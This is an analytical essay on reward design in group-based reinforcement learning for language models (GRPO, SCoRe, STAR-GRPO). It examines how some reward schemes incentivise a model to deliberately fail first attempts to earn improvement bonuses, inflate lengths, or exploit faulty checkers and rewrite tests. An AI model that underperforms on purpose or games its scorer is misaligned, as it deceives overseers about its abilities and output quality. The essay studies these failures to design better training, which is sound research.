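In a tournament, an answer can raise a sibling's reward by losing to it. Suppose each of four answers is rewarded with its win rate against the other three, and one would beat all its siblings, for a reward of 1. If that answer were worse and lost one comparison, its reward would fall to 2/3, and the reward of the sibling that beat it would rise by 1/3.

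In the true gradient, the loss and the gain cancel, as they do for any reward with a constant total. REINFORCE lowers the loser's credit from 1 to 0.67, and GRPO lowers its advantage from 0.5 to 0.17. None of the three updates favours deliberately losing the match. The same is true of ArenaRL's elimination tournament, which always assigns the same set of rewards.

The argument fails if the group's total reward can vary, as it can in Tournament-GRPO, which rescales each group's points to run from 0 to 1. Suppose four answers collect 6, 3, 2 and 1 points, and so get rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If the worst answer had lost its only win to the third, the points would be 6, 3, 3 and 0 and the rewards 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The worst answer's reward would still be 0, and the other three would gain 0.4 in total. GRPO would still penalise the worse answer, giving it an advantage of −0.5 instead of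 −0.4, but the true gradient would favour it.

### A length score set by the extremes

A length reward used by Moonshot AI has the same property. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the company reports that the model's answers grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which made training and use expensive. It therefore added a score that compares the length of each answer with the shortest and longest in the group:

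score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer gets this score. A wrong answer gets the score only if it is negative, and otherwise gets 0. If all the answers have the same length, they all get 0. Moonshot multiplies the score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. It then subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does.

Suppose three correct answers have lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens and scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the longest answer had 900 tokens instead, its score would still be −0.5, but the middle answer's score would rise to 0.375 because its length would now be close to the short end of the range.

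| Length of the longest answer | Total score of the group | Its GRPO advantage | Its Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 900 tokens | 0.375 | −0.625 | 0.375 |

GRPO penalises the 900-token answer more than the 300-token one, as the designer intends. Team-GRPO, which follows the true gradient, favours the 900-token answer because it raises the reward of another answer in the group, which is short by comparison. REINFORCE favours neither length.

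This preference can persist to the end of training. Suppose a policy writes only short or long answers, all of them correct, in groups of eight. If every answer is short, the length scores are all zero. One long answer gets −0.5 but gives each of its seven short siblings 0.5, so the group's total rises from 0 to 3. If q is the share of long answers, the expected average score is

0.5 − q − 0.5(1 − q)⁸ + 0.5q⁸,

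which is highest when q is about 18%. The true gradient would therefore settle on a policy that writes an overlong answer almost one time in five. GRPO and REINFORCE would both eliminate the long answers.

Correcting the sign of GRPO's sibling weight therefore does not always help. The designer of this score wants each answer to be short compared with its siblings and does not need a high group average, so the right target is α = 0, which Gao and colleagues allow.

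GRPO's negative weight can also favour a weak answer because it lowers its siblings' rewards rather than raising them. Suppose two correct answers have 200 and 300 tokens and a wrong one has 100. The correct answers have length scores of 0 and −0.5, and the wrong one gets 0. If the wrong answer were a ten-token guess, it would still get 0, but the 200-token answer would be longer by comparison and its score would fall to −0.16. Considering only the length score, the wrong answer's advantage would rise from 0.17 to 0.22. GRPO thus slightly favours a quick guess over a longer failed attempt.

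### Can relative length scores shorten answers too much?

A relative length score favors the shorter answers in a group, however short they all are. Lengths of 100, 101 and 102 tokens earn the same scores as lengths of 100, 200 and 300. Only the reward for correctness discourages further shortening, and it may not be enough to prevent it.

For example, suppose the length score has a weight of 0.2 and a model solves a problem 90% of the time with long answers. In a group that contains both long and short answers, a long one earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. A short answer earns 1.1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so it earns more on average than a long one if it is correct more than 73% of the time. The model could give up to 17 percentage points of accuracy for brevity. A lower weight would reduce this loss.

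The evidence on over-shortening is consistent with this calculation but doesn't isolate the effect of siblings. In preliminary experiments, Moonshot found that the length score could slow learning early on, so it added the score only later in training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that with length penalties in GRPO, accuracy often collapsed abruptly as answers became shorter, sometimes early in training. This problem motivated a method called GRPO-λ. But the finding concerns length penalties in general, including those that don't compare siblings.

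GRPO-λ applies its length penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers. It compares each answer's length with the average and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths in the group. An overlong correct answer raises both numbers, so it can still raise the rewards of other answers in the group.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which also penalises length less on hard prompts. The method estimates a prompt's difficulty from the share of its samples that are correct, so a wrong answer reduces the length penalty on the other samples for that prompt.

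Suppose all answers in a group have the same length, each correct answer receives a reward of 1, and every answer receives a penalty of c times the share of correct answers. In a group of four, one fewer correct answer lowers each member's penalty by c/4, or c in total, but also removes a reward of 1. The group's total reward therefore rises only if c is greater than 1. With a penalty that large, a group of entirely correct answers would have a negative total reward, so a sensible designer would avoid it.

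The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a finished model trained with a reward that compares answer lengths within a group. The reward applies only to correct answers, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. The paper reports much shorter answers and stable training.

None of this shows a policy writing overlong answers because they raise the scores of other answers in the group. GRPO should eliminate such answers, and nobody appears to have trained a model on Moonshot's length score with the true gradient. The 18% in the example is an untested prediction.

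### Failing first in order to improve

A weak answer can raise another's reward more directly if the model writes one attempt after the other. In self-correction training, the model answers a question, reads its own answer and writes a revision. A designer may want to reward improvement between the two answers, but the easiest way for the model to earn that reward is to write a weak first answer.

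*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, the best-known method of this kind. After its first attempt, the model receives a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error and that it should correct the solution. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and the revision also gets a bonus of w(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second attempts.

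Suppose a designer pooled these rewards and credited both attempts with the total. It would be

r₁ + r₂ + w(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − w) r₁ + (1 + w) r₂.

If w is greater than 1, a correct first attempt lowers the total:

| First attempt, then revision | No bonus | w = 2 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |

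Failing the first attempt on purpose is risky because the revision may fail too. With w = 2, it earns more reward on average unless a revision is at least 33 percentage points more likely to be right after a correct first attempt than after a wrong one. A model that could have answered correctly the first time would probably fix its answer often enough to gain from failing first. With w = 10, the threshold rises to 82 points, so failing first would almost always earn more on average.

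SCoRe uses w = 10 but doesn't pool the rewards. Kumar and colleagues credit each attempt only with its own immediate reward, so the first attempt gets r₁ and the revision gets r₂ plus the bonus. A wrong first attempt therefore gets 0 even if the revision is correct.

This separation also changes the bonus's effect. By the time the model writes the revision, r₁ is fixed, so subtracting w × r₁ works like a baseline and drops out of the expected update, leaving (1 + w) r₂. In expectation, the bonus just gives the revision 11 times the weight it would otherwise have, although the researchers describe it as a reward for progress.

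### What happened to SCoRe's first attempts

Kumar and colleagues worried about the opposite problem. When they trained a model on both attempts without special measures, it learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and leave it unchanged on the second. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real self-correction.

SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that rewards only the revision and strongly penalises the first attempt for drifting from the original model. The weight of this penalty is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary drift penalty. Its purpose is to give the model practice at fixing ordinary mistakes, but it would also make it hard for the model to learn to fail on the first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the bonus.

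The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | First attempt | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |

The bonus made no difference to the accuracy of first attempts, as the derivation predicts. SCoRe's first attempts were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than those of a model trained on single attempts. This difference of nine problems out of 500 could easily be due to chance or to training on two tasks at once.

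On the programming test HumanEval, the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's first attempts fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164, while the accuracy of its revisions rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. These results give no reason to think that SCoRe taught either model to fail on its first attempt.

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the first attempt 80% of the revision's reward, with w = 1. The first attempt's credit is then 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, which still favours a correct first attempt, and the model again stopped correcting itself. With the usual w = 10, the weight on r₁ would be −7. An experiment with that setting would test much more directly whether a model learns to get its first attempt wrong.

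### Later evidence of poor first attempts

Abbasloo and Cheng (*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, November 2026) note that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed answer gives it an incentive to make its first answer worse, so that there is always something to correct. They report that this "has been observed in this codebase" but give no figures or examples, so it isn't clear how often the model did this or how much worse its answers became.

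The Self-Disagreement method trains a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on that argument and answer again. GRPO assigns one pooled reward to the two answers and the ruling. A correct first answer adds 1, a correct ruling adds 0.4 and a correct final answer adds 1. That last amount rises to 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution by itself. The reward drops by 0.5 if the model abandons a correct answer or rejects a correct challenge and ends up wrong.

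If the ruling and the final answer are correct, the totals are:

- First answer right: 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4
- First answer wrong, opposing answer right: 0.4 + 1 = 1.4
- First answer wrong, opposing answer wrong: 0.4 + 2 = 2.4

A wrong first answer can therefore earn at most as much reward as a right one if everything afterwards goes well. The model could gain from failing first only if it were better at recovering from wrong answers than at keeping right ones. But the double reward for a difficult recovery leaves no safety margin. If it were even slightly larger, recovering would earn more than being right throughout.

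Abbasloo and Cheng checked for this exploit by measuring first answers before any challenge. They also trained their own versions of SCoRe. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| Single answers only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 36.9% |

Gains from ordinary learning could hide some deliberate failure when two-attempt training is compared with the untrained model, so training on single answers is a more informative baseline. Self-Disagreement does at least as well as this baseline on both models. SCoRe does so on Qwen3-8B but falls 4 points short on Gemma-2 9B.

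Sabotage probably doesn't explain that shortfall, because SCoRe doesn't reward it. For half of the 100 training steps, SCoRe kept Gemma's first attempts close to the original model's, which left less time for them to improve. About 5% of first attempts were malformed during training, and results varied widely across the three runs. A model can also underperform for its own reasons, even when doing so doesn't raise its reward, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish this from a response to an incentive.

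Other recent methods differ in how much room they leave for the exploit. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, train a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. For a pair of attempts with qualities R₁ and R₂, their general formula for the reward is

R₂ + γR₁ + η × (1 if R₂ is greater than R₁, otherwise 0).

GRPO credits both attempts with this total. The bonus η doesn't depend on the size of the improvement, so a tiny deliberate flaw is enough to earn it. If the model can reach a final quality of 0.80, it earns the whole bonus by starting at 0.79 but none by starting at 0.80, and the flaw lowers the rest of the reward by only 0.01γ. Tang and colleagues got their best results with γ = 0, which gives the first chart no reward of its own. Any positive η would then reward the model for making the first chart worse on purpose.

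Tang and colleagues begin training with a stage that lacks this incentive. The model writes one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and only the revisions enter the update. A first attempt therefore can't gain from a later improvement, and because all eight revisions start from the same attempt, its quality doesn't affect which of them does best. They found that first attempts still improved during this stage.

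*ScRPO* (2025) separates the attempts even more strictly. It collects wrong answers, asks the model to analyse and correct them, and rewards only the text of the analysis and correction, so a successful correction never makes the original mistake more likely. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) still rewards the whole sequence of attempts. It rewards improvements and penalises declines, and it also penalises a lack of improvement until an answer reaches the highest quality. This design is meant to keep the model from sacrificing good answers for later gains.

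SCoRe's safeguard doesn't always work. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) applied SCoRe's first stage to a small model, and the drift penalty on first attempts became very large, meaning that these attempts had moved far from the original model. The paper attributes this to the model's limited ability to correct itself. Large drift doesn't show that the model learned to give worse first answers to gain reward for correcting them, but it means one protection against this failed.

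The incentive is clear from the arithmetic, and Abbasloo and Cheng's remark shows that at least one training system has produced the behaviour. There is no controlled experiment that varies only how credit for the improvement is assigned and measures the effect on first attempts.

### An inflated score among honest ones

An answer can also change the advantages of other answers in its group without changing their rewards. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so the first answer's advantage, its reward minus the average, is 0.2. If a flaw in the scorer raises the last reward from 0.2 to 1.0, the average rises to 0.6. The first answer's advantage then falls to 0, and those of the two middle answers fall from 0 to −0.2.

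*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a structural weakness of group comparison, which it clearly is within a single group. But if the scorer gives each answer a fixed reward, inflated or not, the shift in the baseline only adds noise and doesn't change the expected update. The lasting harm comes from the inflated answers themselves, which training makes more common.

That harm can be severe. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The model gave more accepted wrong answers than correct ones at the start, so the experiment shows how a common exploit takes over but is weaker evidence about rare ones.

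Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect on siblings more than noise. In the example, the best honest answer leads the middle ones by 1.41 before the score is inflated and by 0.82 afterwards. If the inflated reward were 10, the lead would be only 0.05, and the model would learn almost nothing from the group about which honest answer is better.

Reducing the suspicious answer's advantage afterwards doesn't fix this, because the other advantages have already been calculated. STAR-GRPO therefore scores every answer in two ways and treats a large disagreement between the scores as a sign of an unreliable reward. An answer whose reward looks unreliable counts for less when the method estimates the centre of the group, and its advantage is reduced too. If the rewards look unreliable across the whole group, the method reduces all the group's advantages.

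Tian and colleagues analyse a group in which one answer has a suspiciously high reward and all the others have 0. For eight answers and a reliability of 0.1 for the suspicious one, their formulas give these advantages:

| Method | Suspicious answer | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, then multiplied by reliability | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| Average and standard deviation weighted by reliability | 0.84 | −0.12 |
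| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.10 | between −0.014 and 0.014 |

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses the same order of operations for models that cheat at programming by rewriting the tests. It checks the model's internal activity for signs of cheating and subtracts a penalty from the rewards of suspicious answers before GRPO normalises the group, so the group's average and standard deviation include the penalty.

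Tian and colleagues tested STAR-GRPO in two settings. In one, the scorer decoded the policy's token IDs with the wrong vocabulary, so the policy could earn a high score for text that didn't deserve it. Under GRPO, the faulty score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and answers grew to the maximum length. With STAR-GRPO, the score for the properly decoded text rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

This comparison provides little evidence about the treatment of siblings, because STAR-GRPO trained directly on the correct score and GRPO trained on the faulty one. The answers' average reliability also stayed above 0.98, so the new weights rarely had much effect.

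The other setting is a better test, since both methods trained on the same score. Qwen3-4B learned to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against a list of criteria. STAR-GRPO also used grades that another model gave without the list, but only to assess reliability. An independent judge gave STAR-GRPO's answers 0.317 and GRPO's 0.271, although GRPO had the higher training score, 0.564 to 0.549.

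The result suggests that giving unreliable rewards less influence reduces exploitation of the scorer. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from protecting honest answers in the same group, because STAR-GRPO also shrinks the advantages of suspicious answers and uses a second grader. A comparison with a version of GRPO that applies the same reliability weights only after normalisation would separate these effects.
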